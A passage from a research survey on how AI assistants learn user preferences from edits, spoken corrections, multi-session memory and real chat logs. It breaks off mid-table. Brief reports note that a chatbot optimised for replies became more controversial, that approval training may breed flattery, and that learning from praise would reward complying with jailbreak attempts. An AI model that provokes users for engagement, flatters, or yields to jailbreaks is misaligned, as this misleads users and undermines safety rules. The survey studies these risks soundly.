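CIPHER cut the editing of emails by 73% without being able to tell which kind of email it was writing. Its retrieval step is supposed to find past contexts of the same kind. It did so 76% of the time on summaries in the best-performing version, but only about 26% of the time on emails, where random retrieval would get 25% because there were four kinds of email.

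A later test of the same tasks suggests a likely explanation. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rated how well drafts matched the hidden preferences, on a scale from −2 to 2. Emails scored 0.86 when the assistant had no description of the preference and 1.57 when it knew the preference. Summaries written without a description scored −0.74. The email preferences overlap and resemble what the model does by default, so a fairly generic description may satisfy most of them. This doesn't explain why the single-description methods did so much worse than CIPHER on emails. One possibility is that CIPHER keeps any phrase that leads to an accepted draft, so it can settle on a description that suits all four kinds of email.

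In the same test, one version of CIPHER reduced the average edit to an email from 48 tokens to 12, yet its description of the user's preference was closest to the correct one only 3% of the time. Less editing helps the user, but it doesn't show that the system has correctly inferred what she wants.

On summaries, where the preferences differ more, CIPHER's descriptions were closest to the correct preference 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Gao and colleagues checked the failures by hand and found that most came from the step that explains an edit. The model often missed that the user wanted short sentences, or that a text should address the reader as "you". The step that merges retrieved notes also lost detail. If some notes listed "second-person narrative" and others just "narrative", the merged phrase often included only "narrative".

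Gao and colleagues also ran a small check with people. Seven raters from their personal network compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER's version to the best baseline's in 11 of them (73.3%). Three people also edited 20 outputs, some from CIPHER and some from an assistant that knew the preference. They changed an average of 211 tokens in CIPHER's outputs and 98 in the others. The editing test included no drafts from an assistant that never learns, so it can't show how much work CIPHER saved. The participants also worked to a style the researchers gave them. Their choices show that people can recognise the difference in the output, but CIPHER didn't have to learn anything about the participants.

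### Testing a description before keeping it

CIPHER explains each edit once, without checking whether its explanation would have produced the user's version. Two later algorithms add this check. In *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024), the model writes a new draft from its description of the user's preferences, compares the draft with the user's text, revises the description, and tries again up to three times. PREDICT then splits the description into parts such as "use emojis" and checks each part against other texts by the same user.

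PREDICT was tested in a simple game as well as on writing. In the game, a simulated user walks around a five-by-five grid, collecting objects whose shape or colour it likes and avoiding those it dislikes. It also picks up neutral objects that lie on its shortest route, so a pickup may reflect convenience, much as an edit may reflect what was easiest to delete. The user had only four preferences, but the overlap between PREDICT's guesses and the true set averaged 0.49, where 1 would be perfect. The reported 66.2% improvement is relative to a method that copies the user's moves, and that method had learned almost nothing from so few examples.

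Its successor, PROSE, works in much the same way but allows up to five attempts. In the main writing tests, both algorithms learn from texts that the user writes independently, not from edits. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had concluded that edits were a poor source of evidence, partly because a draft influences its editor. In their example, the assistant wrongly decides that a user likes questions and answers, and summarises an article on hot dogs in that form. The simulated user wants a text for young children. It rewrites the draft in childish language ("a yummy snack") but keeps all the questions, which makes the assistant's wrong guess look correct. When it summarises the article from scratch, it writes two ordinary paragraphs.

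They also found that edit cost can be a poor measure of similarity. Two haiku about hot dogs were 17 token edits apart, while one of them was 16 edits away from a plain sentence on the same subject. They therefore left editing out of PLUME, the benchmark they introduced with PREDICT. Instead, GPT-4o plays the user and writes its own version of every summary or email, and the assistant learns from these samples.

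The simulated users in PLUME have preferences chosen to be unlike a model's normal output. One user wants documents summarised as a rhyming screenplay with modern slang and as many semicolons as possible. This makes it easy to recognise when an assistant has inferred the preferences, but few real people want summaries like these.

PROSE beat CIPHER by 33% on PLUME, and PREDICT beat CIPHER by 41% on an earlier version of PLUME. These percentages are points on a scale where an assistant with no description of the user's preferences scores 0 and one that knows the true preference scores 100. They don't measure how much less editing was needed. CIPHER scores about 40 and PROSE about 73, based on the averages that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report.

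Much of that gain came from better prompts rather than the new steps. CIPHER's method with PROSE's prompts scored about 61, so the prompts account for roughly 21 of the 33 points. CIPHER's original prompt calls for "a short phrase" and only for widely used preferences, which makes it poorly suited to a user who wants rhyme and semicolons. Repeated refinement contributed most of the rest, while checking each part against other samples added less than two points. PROSE also used about six times as many tokens as the simpler method with the same prompts.

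The check removes notes that fit only one text, such as an instruction to include personal details about characters. It also makes mistakes, such as discarding "use rhetorical questions sparingly" because the user asked them often, although the user did want rhetorical questions.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) reused the PRELUDE tasks to compare ways of changing a model's weights. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reused PLUME to study steering vectors, which change a model's style by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. In the steering study, the system receives the preference instead of having to infer it.

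### Readable descriptions or raw examples

Gao and colleagues give several reasons for keeping the model fixed and describing preferences in words. Fine-tuning is expensive, threatens safety assurances, and could make the model worse at other tasks. Prompts also work with models that a developer can reach only through another company's service, and a user can read a description and correct it.

The descriptions are also short. Over 200 summaries, CIPHER used about 300,000 tokens, the method that puts similar past edits into the prompt used 800,000, and an assistant that never learns used 150,000.

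The strongest argument for written descriptions seems to be that users can correct them, but none of these experiments let users do this. The argument also assumes that a user would recognise her preferences in the description. On PLUME, GPT-4o rated PROSE's descriptions at 1.5 out of 4 for similarity to the true preference, between "slightly similar" and "moderately similar". In one example, the user wanted texts in the style of a tweet. After five attempts, the description asked for hashtags, ampersands and emojis but never mentioned tweets. This list might puzzle a user, though she could replace it with a single line.

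A model shown raw examples doesn't have to put the user's style into words. On PLUME, showing the model the user's earlier texts scored about 84 on the 100-point scale, compared with 73 for PROSE. The examples worked best for structural preferences, such as a tweet format, while PROSE did better with tone, such as sharp criticism. Giving the model both raised the score to about 88, so the two methods seem to complement each other.

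Raw examples were much less useful on PRELUDE, where they hardly reduced the editing of emails and did worse than CIPHER on summaries. The benchmarks differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that PLUME's examples are text the user wrote without the assistant, while PRELUDE's are the user's rewrites of the assistant's drafts. If a product has only edits to learn from, raw examples may therefore help it less than the PLUME results suggest.

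PROSE slightly outperformed raw examples when GPT-4o inferred the preferences. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues take this as a sign that PROSE benefits more from a stronger model. However, GPT-4o also played the user and graded the results, so PROSE may have gained from describing styles in terms that the same model would use. Small changes in wording and order do affect performance, which dropped by 11% on average when the researchers sorted the parts of a description by length instead of leaving them in the model's own order.

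The PROSE paper's human evaluation was a little larger than Gao and colleagues'. Sixteen participants compared finished texts and preferred PROSE combined with raw examples over raw examples alone 69.4% of the time, and over CIPHER 91.8% of the time. The participants didn't write or edit anything, and the preferences to be inferred again came from the benchmark. The paper calls for a full-scale human trial.

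### From simulated editors to real ones

A simulated user edits according to a fixed preference, stated in a short phrase that it is given every time. It doesn't get tired, and it makes no edits for any other reason. Success with such a user shows that a language model can recover a preference under these conditions, but gives very little evidence of how often the same method would succeed with people.

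Gröner and Chiou made the most direct comparison so far in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, running a simplified version of PRELUDE with both human and simulated editors. The task was to adapt summaries of encyclopaedia articles for a given audience, such as young children watching television or busy managers. One assistant never learned from edits, one was given the five previous edits as raw examples, and one kept a running list of inferred preferences.

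When GPT-4o did the editing, both learning methods beat the non-learning assistant after a single edit but didn't improve further in the remaining rounds. With human editors, the raw examples produced no significant improvement across ten summaries. The running list did, but participants in that group had mostly just cut sentences, so Gröner and Chiou didn't trust the result and concluded that neither method had helped.

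The edits help explain the difference. For the children's audience, GPT-4o's revised summaries averaged 157 tokens and people's averaged 88. GPT-4o's versions were also easier to read and used a more repetitive vocabulary. GPT-4o tended to rephrase everything in an exaggerated children's style, which makes the preference obvious, while people often just deleted a few sentences. The assistant correctly noted from such cuts that the user had shortened the summary significantly, but it didn't record the lengths before and after, and later summaries were no shorter.

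This doesn't prove that CIPHER or PROSE would fail with people. The experiment left out retrieval of similar contexts and used simpler learning methods than either algorithm. Of the 64 people who finished, the researchers excluded 18 for working too fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, so only 30 remained across three groups. Some of those 16 may have been satisfied with it. The slower running-list method also lost more participants than the others, perhaps because they had to wait longer for each summary. Still, the gain found with a simulated editor disappeared when people did the editing, so such gains are hard to take at face value.

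In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited a language model's drafts to sound like their own writing. The edits brought the drafts closer to what the participants wrote unaided, but the results still resembled the model's writing more than theirs. The hot dog problem therefore affects people too, and a system that treats the edited text as exactly what the user wants will learn some of its own habits as if they were the user's preferences.

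Edit cost also measures a person's opinion of a draft less reliably than a simulated user's. Gröner and Chiou asked participants to rate each draft from 0 to 100 before revising it, and the ratings correlated at only −0.32 with the amount of editing that followed. A person may dislike a draft and send it anyway, or like it and still edit it heavily. PRELUDE's simulated user can't show this mismatch, because it edits a draft only after GPT-4 has judged it unsuitable.

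## Experiments on corrections and changing preferences over many sessions

The simulated user in PRELUDE had fixed preferences and could give feedback only by editing. Real users also tell an assistant what is wrong, expect it to remember when they return, and sometimes change their preferences between sessions. More recent experiments add spoken corrections, separate sessions and, in some cases, preferences that change halfway through.

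### Carrying corrections into the next session

In *MultiSessionCollab*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 users whose preferences stay the same. Each user has three preferences about how an assistant should work with her, such as putting the key takeaways at the end of a response. She and the assistant solve 20 problems from each of five test sets, which cover mathematics, logic, medicine and general knowledge, with a separate session for each problem.

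The user keeps a draft answer that the assistant can't see. She adds to it only when a response is helpful and follows her preferences. Otherwise, she states the preference that the assistant ignored. After each session, the assistant writes a reflection on what it learned about her and updates its memory, which goes into the next session's prompt.

With the open model Llama 3.3 70B as the assistant, memory reduced the simulated user's corrections from 2.98 to 1.96 per session and raised the share of correct final answers from 41.8% to 46.4%. With Mem0, a widely used system that extracts facts from conversations and retrieves them later, the figures were 2.19 corrections and 43.3%. Mehri and colleagues found that Mem0 tended to keep facts about the problem, while the reflections recorded how the user liked to work. The gain in correct answers results partly from the experiment's design, because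 the simulated user refuses to learn from a response in the wrong style, whereas a real person can often get the right answer from an explanation that is more technical than they would like.

The benefit grew fastest in the first five sessions. A user with only three unchanging preferences still had to correct the assistant about twice per session on average. An assistant given the true preferences at the start did about as well as the one with memory, which means that much of the remaining difficulty was probably in following the preferences rather than learning them.

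Nineteen people also tried both assistants over three sessions each. In the coding sessions, the median conversation length fell from 8 turns to 6 with memory and rose from 8 to 10 without it. The participants adopted preferences like those of the simulated users, so the study tests whether an assistant retains what people tell it but provides little evidence on whether it can discover their own tastes. Participants found the personalisation less effective when the sessions mixed writing, mathematics and coding.

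### How fast to forget

Suppose a user deletes the formal closing from ten emails, then comes to like formal closings and starts adding them. An assistant that counts every edit equally needs eleven new edits before it switches, since the tenth only produces a tie.

It can switch sooner if older evidence counts for less. If each observation counts 0.8 times as much as the next one, the latest has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.8, and the one before that 0.64. The ten old edits start with a total weight of 1 + 0.8 + … + 0.8⁹ = 4.46, and each new edit reduces this by a fifth.

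| New edits | Weight for no closing | Weight for a closing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.46 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.57 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.86 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 2.29 | 2.44 |

Three new edits are enough. The disadvantage is that the total weight can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, however long the history. A thousand deletions of the closing therefore count for barely more than ten, and four contrary edits outweigh them all, even if the user made those four in letters to a solicitor during a single bad week.

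A factor of 0.95 raises the limit to 20. The assistant then needs seven new edits to switch after ten old ones, and fourteen after a very long history. The solicitor's exceptions no longer make it switch, but it annoys the user who really has changed her mind. The best factor depends on how often preferences change compared with how often exceptions come in runs.

Forgetting should also work separately for each kind of task. If the user writes fifty emails between two annual reports, a single discount across all tasks leaves the first report with almost no weight when she starts the second, even though her taste in reports may not have changed.

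Assistants that store preferences as text usually have no weights to discount, so they forget in other ways. *ScrapMem* (2026) compresses stored images so that a memory's fidelity depends on its age. The paper also describes other systems that revise or consolidate their entries. Deleting an old entry can be a mistake, because stale memories can still be useful, as *PACMI* (2026) notes. A user may well ask for a letter "like the ones I sent last year".

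### Asking first and learning from mistakes

Any method of forgetting old evidence needs new evidence to replace it. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of getting it: asking the user before acting and listening to her complaints afterwards. Their agent, PAHF, works in three steps.

1. It searches its memory for notes that bear on the request. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks a question and stores the answer.
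2. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer.
3. If the user objects to the result, a language model decides whether her objection contains personal information and condenses it into a note. The agent merges this note with the most similar one in memory, or adds it as a new one if nothing is similar enough.

In the paper's illustration, Kate asks for a drink, and the agent learns by asking that she prefers Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and when the agent brings Coke again, she says she prefers tea when sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but she now wants coffee. Asking helped on the first day, but on the other two the agent had a note that seemed to answer the question, so it had no apparent reason to ask.

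The experiment has four phases. In phase 1, the agent starts with an empty memory and learns from simulated users. Phase 2 tests it on new tasks without feedback. Phase 3 repeats the phase 1 tasks, but the users have new preferences, so the same request now has a different right answer. Phase 4 tests the agent on the new preferences, again without feedback.

One set of tasks involves fetching and putting away objects in homes and offices. The agent reads a description of the scene and picks an action from a list, with no physical robot involved. The set has 40 users and 1,200 tasks per phase. The users have deliberately unusual preferences that depend on their situation, so common sense is little help in predicting them. One user, Alex, normally drinks black coffee but wants herbal tea when drowsy because he believes that rest cures fatigue. After his preferences change, he believes in stimulation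 instead and wants an energy drink when drowsy.

The other set of tasks is online shopping, with 20 users and 900 tasks per phase. The agent chooses one of three products or buys nothing. A product is acceptable only if all its features are, and many of the wrong products have just one unacceptable feature. To change the users' preferences, the researchers reshuffle which features each user prefers, accepts and dislikes.

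Liang and colleagues measure the cost of learning with the average cumulative personalisation error. If PEₛ is the share of tasks the agent gets wrong on its s-th pass through the learning tasks, the error after t passes is

ACPEₜ = (1/t)(PE₁ + … + PEₜ)

An agent that gets 60%, 40% and then 20% of tasks wrong has an ACPE of 40%, twice its latest error rate, because the measure also counts the early mistakes. The table below gives the success rates (%) in the two test phases, with GPT-4o as both agent and user.

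| Agent | Objects, before the change | Objects, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Only asks beforehand | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Only learns from feedback afterwards | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After the change, the agent that only asks beforehand did worse on the object tasks than an agent with no memory at all. Once its memory contained a note that Avery's preferred drink was herbal tea, a request for "my favourite drink" no longer looked ambiguous, so it stopped asking and kept bringing tea. It asked few questions in phase 3 even though it was repeatedly wrong. Feedback after the action can correct a belief that the agent would never have questioned, because it doesn't depend on the agent being unsure. With a stronger model, GPT-4.1, as the agent, PAHF's score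 after the change rose to 78.8%, but the agent that only asks stayed at 35.1%.

The shopping results are less dramatic. After the change, the agent that only asks scored twice as high as the one with no memory, but 14 points below PAHF. Every agent that learns did better on the second set of preferences than on the first, so comparing the two columns can't show how much harm the change did. The agents should instead be compared with each other within a phase.

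Asking the user before acting added little to the final success rate of an agent that also learns from complaints (68.8% on the object tasks, against 68.3% without asking, a difference within the noise). Asking mainly prevented mistakes early on, when the agent knew nothing about the user, and PAHF had the lowest cumulative error.

A theorem in the paper explains why complaints matter so much. Suppose a preference switches once in 100 rounds, at a random moment, and nothing in the requests reveals it. An agent that never learns from its mistakes can only guess when to switch, and even with the best guess, its expected number of mistakes is at least 25. An agent that updates after its first mistake makes only one. More generally, suppose up to K switches occur in T rounds, a share γ of the rounds is ambiguous, and the agent can ask k questions with m possible answers in each ambiguous round.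 The expected number of mistakes is then at most about K + γT/mᵏ. With two switches in 100 rounds, 30 ambiguous rounds, and one four-way question in each of them, this bound is about 9.5 mistakes.

The proof assumes that the agent asks only when it is unsure. An agent that occasionally checked a belief it was sure of ("still herbal tea?") could discover a changed preference without making a mistake first, but the experiment didn't include one. The proof also assumes that every mistake brings a truthful correction that identifies the right action. The simulated users nearly meet this assumption, and even announce their changes of mind, saying "herbal tea used to be my favorite, but now I prefer coffee". A real person may accept the wrong drink without correcting the agent.

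### Four things that look like drift

Without that announcement, a user who says "coffee, please" to an assistant with a note about tea could mean several things.

| What has happened | Signals | What to do with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Her preference has changed | She says so, or makes the same correction repeatedly where the old note used to work | Replace it, keeping the old version with its dates |
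| The context is different | Corrections cluster by time of day, recipient or type of task, and the old preference still holds elsewhere | Add a condition |
| This is an exception | She says "this time" or gives a reason that will soon expire, and then goes back to her usual choice | Leave it alone |
| The note was always wrong | It came from one or two ambiguous observations, and the original evidence also fits the new explanation | Remove it, along with anything the system inferred from it |

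From a user's choices alone, an assistant needs time to tell whether a correction reflects a changed preference, a new context or an exception. The user keeps the new choice everywhere if her preference has changed, alternates between the old and new choices in a pattern if the context matters, and returns to the old choice if the correction was an exception. An assistant that can't wait can ask whether the correction is for today or for good, which the user can answer in one word.

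To tell whether a user's preferences have changed or the system misread them earlier, the system has to check the edits that led to its conclusion. If it noted "prefers brevity" because of cuts that all removed the same disclaimer, a long email that the user accepts today isn't evidence that their preferences have changed. The system can only discover this if it kept the edits themselves or, like Grundy, its reasons for the note.

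Liang and colleagues include a prompt for detecting preference drift. It instructs the model to look for phrases such as "changed my mind about" and to answer no if the user has only added a condition, such as liking something when tired. This distinguishes changed preferences from context-dependent ones well enough when the user explains herself, but it can't detect a change that shows only in her behavior.

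### Giving a correction the right scope

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for coding assistants that makes these distinctions when a user makes a correction. The system converts each lasting correction into a rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions.

TellOnce first uses a language model to check whether the user's message might contain something to learn. If so, it reads the recent conversation to find out what the correction refers to, and works out what the user rejects, what she still accepts and what she may want in future, quoting her exact words for each point. It then determines the correction's scope. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" applies to the current task, so TellOnce stores nothing. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project. If the scope remains unclear, the system creates no rule.

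TellOnce then compares the correction with the existing rules. If a user who once asked for concise answers now says "be detailed this time", the old rule stays, but if she says "from now on, be more detailed", TellOnce revises it. The system may remove a requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it, and it stores each rule with the feedback that supports it. This protects old rules from careless updates, but it also means that a preference the user silently drops will remain in force, and TellOnce won't give it less weight as it ages.

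Zhou and colleagues tested these decisions on 192 instructions they wrote in versions with different scopes. The system rejected all 48 that applied only to the current task and deferred all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. It admitted 113 of the 120 lasting ones, and the extracted rule preserved the full meaning in 105 of the 120. The test of revision was much smaller, with 16 real corrections from three users. TellOnce chose the right kind of update in 15, but it also found the right rule to update in only 13, mostly because several existing rules were similar.

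### Remembering a correction without obeying it

Rules also have to affect what the assistant does. In a preliminary test, Zhou and colleagues collected 142 cases from about two months of one person's work in which a coding assistant had done something the user objected to. They made 19 new tasks from these cases, with 29 checks on whether the assistant followed the user's preferences, such as deleting temporary files before finishing.

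Averaged over six models, assistants passed 31.6% of the checks with no information about the user, 42.5% with Mem0, and 55.0% with all the rules written in the prompt. Showing only the relevant rules made no real difference (54.0%). Adding an explicit test for each rule and checking the assistant's work against it raised the pass rate to 70.1%. In many failures, the assistant acknowledged a rule or even repeated it in its plan, but then didn't follow it.

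*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found the same weakness with facts. The agent acted on the current value of a fact in only 30 of the 55 test episodes where the retrieved text contained it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) therefore tests separately whether an assistant knows a preference and whether it acts on it.

TellOnce writes a check for a rule where it can, tries it on made-up examples that follow or break the rule, and discards it if the results are wrong. During later tasks, failing a check can block an action or send a response back for revision. Many preferences can't be checked this way. In one test, 19 of 31 rules couldn't be judged reliably from what the system could observe, and only 8 of the other 12 got a check that passed all its examples. A rule without a check stays in the prompt as guidance.

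The main experiment used tasks from ClawArena, where an agent answers questions about a collection of files that changes as it works, and from the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. Three simulated users corrected the agent during the learning tasks. The researchers then froze its memory and gave it new tasks without corrections. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the agent violated at least one applicable preference. PGMem is the best competing memory system, and the fourth row shows the results of using TellOnce's rules without selecting or checking them.

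| Method | ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.8 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 |
| Mem0 | 83.1 | 93.0 | 96.1 | 53.6 | 47.5 | 33.8 |
| PGMem | 73.6 | 81.5 | 88.1 | 36.5 | 15.6 | 32.7 |
| All rules as text | 54.6 | 58.7 | 86.3 | 16.8 | 16.9 | 18.2 |
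| TellOnce | 34.7 | 39.2 | 68.8 | 13.6 | 12.6 | 14.5 |

On travel planning, well-written rules account for most of the improvement, and checking adds only a few points. Checking matters much more on ClawArena, but the best agent still violates a preference on a third of the questions. Scores on the tasks themselves hardly change.

One model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, wrote the rules, checked the agent's work before delivery and judged the violations. The competing systems also used it to manage their memories, but only TellOnce could revise a response until the same model that served as judge approved it, which may have inflated its results. The researchers compared their simulated user with five real ones at 790 points in recorded conversations. The simulated user was good at predicting when a person would object (an F1 score of 0.906, where 1 is perfect), but its objection matched the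 person's preference only about two thirds of the time.

### Outdated memories that stay in use

A correct update doesn't help if the old version remains in memory and the assistant retrieves it. Retrieval by similarity doesn't prevent this because, as *PACMI* points out, an outdated note can be just as relevant to the request as the current one. *A-TMA* (2026) distinguishes old facts, current facts and the transitions between them, so that the same memory can answer both "what do I like?" and "what did I use to like?"

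*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) measured how often assistants reuse outdated information. Its benchmark, Memora, simulates ten people who talk to an assistant over a week (155 sessions on average), a month (615) or three months (1,991). During these sessions, they add, update and delete preferences, activities and goals. Test questions require the assistant to recall something, reason from several facts, or make a recommendation.

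A conventional score only checks that an answer contains the right information. Uddin and colleagues subtract a penalty for outdated information:

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA))

MPA is the share of required items that the answer contains, FAA is the share of outdated items that it leaves out, and λ is the share of the question's criteria that concern outdated items. Suppose a good film recommendation must reflect three current tastes and avoid Christopher Nolan, whose films have begun to bore the user. An answer that reflects all three tastes but suggests a Nolan film scores 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. That seems too high if the user asked for only one film, because they probably won't enjoy the one suggested.

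Six memory systems lost an average of 18 points to this penalty after a week of conversations and 29 after three months, out of a possible 300 across the three kinds of question. Their scores before the penalty also fell over that period, so the share they lost rose from about an eighth to more than a quarter. They relied more on information they should have discarded as they stored more. For language models that read the conversation history directly, the penalty fell from 33 points to 18, but only because the longer histories didn't fit in the context window, so outdated material was lost along with everything else that was cut.

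The researchers also examined 25 failed recommendations by the best memory system and traced 16 to outdated memories. In one, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the assistant suggested a historical biography. Failures of recall and reasoning mostly happened because the system retrieved only some of the relevant notes, so deleting old entries more aggressively would not have fixed those.

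Memora's users state their changes explicitly, but people often only imply them. *STALE* (2026) tests models on 400 cases in which a later remark implicitly invalidates an earlier memory. Models did not always apply the update, even when they detected that a memory was outdated. They were also easily misled by questions worded as if the old information were still true, and had particular trouble when one change should have invalidated several other memories. For example, if a user mentions that she has become a vegetarian, a note about her favourite steakhouse is also out of date.

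### Changes that researchers wrote in advance

In all these experiments, the researchers decided when preferences would change, if they changed at all. Mehri's users keep the same preferences throughout, as do the simulated users who teach TellOnce. Liang's users change theirs all at once between two phases, and explain what they want when the agent gets it wrong. An agent that recovers from this has shown that it can replace a belief after a clear correction. It may still fail with a novice who slowly becomes an expert, because each of the agent's explanations is only slightly longer than she needs and none is bad enough to complain about. The theorem's bound of one mistake per switch doesn't help with such gradual change.

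The scripts also can't show how often real preferences change, how long exceptions last, or how many corrections a person will make before giving up. A developer would need those figures to choose between forgetting factors of 0.8 and 0.95. The scripts leave out preference changes that the assistant itself causes, for instance by using one style until the user gets used to it.

Uddin and colleagues argue that their simulation is, if anything, too easy, because real users are vaguer and contradict themselves, so a system that fails on Memora is unlikely to succeed with people. The point about vagueness is plausible, but the frequency of changes makes the benchmark harder than real use. Over three months, its simulated users hold about 22 conversations a day and update or delete something nearly five times a day. Many of those changes concern errands and expenses, but few people revise what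 they have told an assistant that often. A system that gets confused at that rate might still cope with someone who changes her mind twice a year.

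## Feedback found in logs of real conversations

Logs of real conversations contain complaints, thanks, repeated requests and abrupt departures that nobody scripted, whereas a simulated user complains because researchers instructed it to. But researchers have to decide what each reaction in the logs means.

### Judging a chatbot by how people reply

An early attempt used BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) marked 3.1 million of its messages from August 2022 to January 2023 as good or bad according to what the person did next. One version counted a message as good if the person replied at all. Others required a reply of at least 5 or 20 words, or one that a separate program classified as positive or joyful.

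For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict the mark from the conversation up to that point. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the system picked the one with the highest predicted score. Crowdworkers compared these replies with the original chatbot's. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons the new version won minus the percentage it lost.

| Signal | Lead over original | Controversial replies (%) | Unfriendly replies (%) | Replies seeking information (%) |
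|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | – | 17.0 | 9.0 | 32.5 |
| Person replied | −1.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 47.5 |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 | 46.0 |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 60.0 |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 49.0 |

Aiming for any reply didn't improve the chatbot and made it more controversial, possibly because provoking people gets them to answer. Aiming for long replies produced the largest improvement, even though some long replies are tirades. Each percentage comes from 200 responses, so the rise in unfriendliness from 9% to 12.5% is only seven responses and could be chance. The chatbot gave 17 controversial responses with the joy signal and 49 with the reply signal, a difference much less likely to be chance.

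A chatbot that aims to make users happy might learn to flatter them, as might systems trained on approval ratings. In Pang and colleagues' study, insincere responses rose only from 20% to 22.5%. They trained a single classifier for each signal, covering all users, so the results show which reactions are useful evidence of quality in general, but not what any one person likes.

### What people write after an answer

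Most later work uses two public collections of conversations with assistants. WildChat contains logs that people shared in exchange for free access to GPT models. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, so it contains more trick questions and badly defined tasks than WildChat.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 WildChat conversations with more than one turn, and in 454 of the first 1,000 from LMSYS. They sort it into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a fault, pointing out a fault and saying how to fix it, and asking for something the answer left out.

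The share of individual messages that contain feedback is lower, and it depends heavily on the definition. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat. Excluding opening requests, about 55% of messages were new requests, 36% were renewed attempts with some feedback, 7% repeated the request without adding anything, and 2% were praise. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) used a different model to classify a sample of 10,000 follow-ups and found that 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The first paper counts refining a request as feedback, while *WildReward* looks for explicit feedback, such as pointing out an error.

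Researchers disagree about whether some messages are positive or negative feedback. If a user asks the assistant to say more about its second point, the request can count as a complaint that something was missing under Don-Yehiya's categories. Peng and colleagues treat relevant follow-up questions as "positive engagement". Both readings are plausible, and the right one may differ from user to user.

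In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations to study when feedback occurs. They discarded one conversation because of a labelling error. The table shows how many of the remaining messages they counted as feedback.

| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
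| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Feedback becomes more common as a conversation goes on, and nearly all of it is negative. Jin and colleagues found the same trend, with renewed attempts making up 83% of messages after the fifth turn. The exact shares are less certain, partly because the LMSYS conversations came from a set in which earlier annotators had already found feedback. The detection scores in the paper's appendix are also inconsistent. Based on one set of scores, about two thirds of the test messages contained feedback, but based on another, only about a quarter did.

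When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were false alarms. The previous prompt had found only 27%. Human annotators agreed with each other reasonably well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so people can identify feedback fairly consistently. But anyone who builds a user model from complaints detected this way will miss most of the user's feedback.

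### What prompts complaints and praise

Liu and colleagues found that complaints don't come mainly from refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere. Vague requests were a more likely cause in LMSYS, where requests that led to complaints scored 0.23 for quality, compared with 0.31 for random ones. The score averages seven features, such as specificity and complexity. There was no such difference in WildChat. A complaint may therefore reflect a poorly worded request as well as a poor answer.

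Praise is even less reliable. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise had the lowest score, 0.18, and in both collections they were slightly more toxic than random requests. Many came from users who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. A system that repeats whatever users praise would learn to comply with such requests too.

Even rare errors of this kind can matter. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on WildChat feedback. Among about 186,000 training examples, they found and corrected 572 complaints about refusals that the researchers considered justified. Without this correction, the model's accuracy at preferring a refusal when refusing was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

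### Training on the content of complaints

A complaint often explains what was wrong with an answer, and Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from that explanation. They had GPT-4o-mini write three sets of new answers to requests from the logs. The first set answered random requests, and the second answered requests whose original answer had drawn a complaint. The third answered the same requests as the second, but GPT-4o-mini was also shown the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations of each type.

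They tested the models on MTBench, a set of 80 short questions written by researchers, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer, harder and come from real users. Higher scores are better on both tests, but the scales are different.

| Model and logs | MTBench, random | MTBench, complaint hidden | MTBench, complaint shown | WildBench, random | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
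|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
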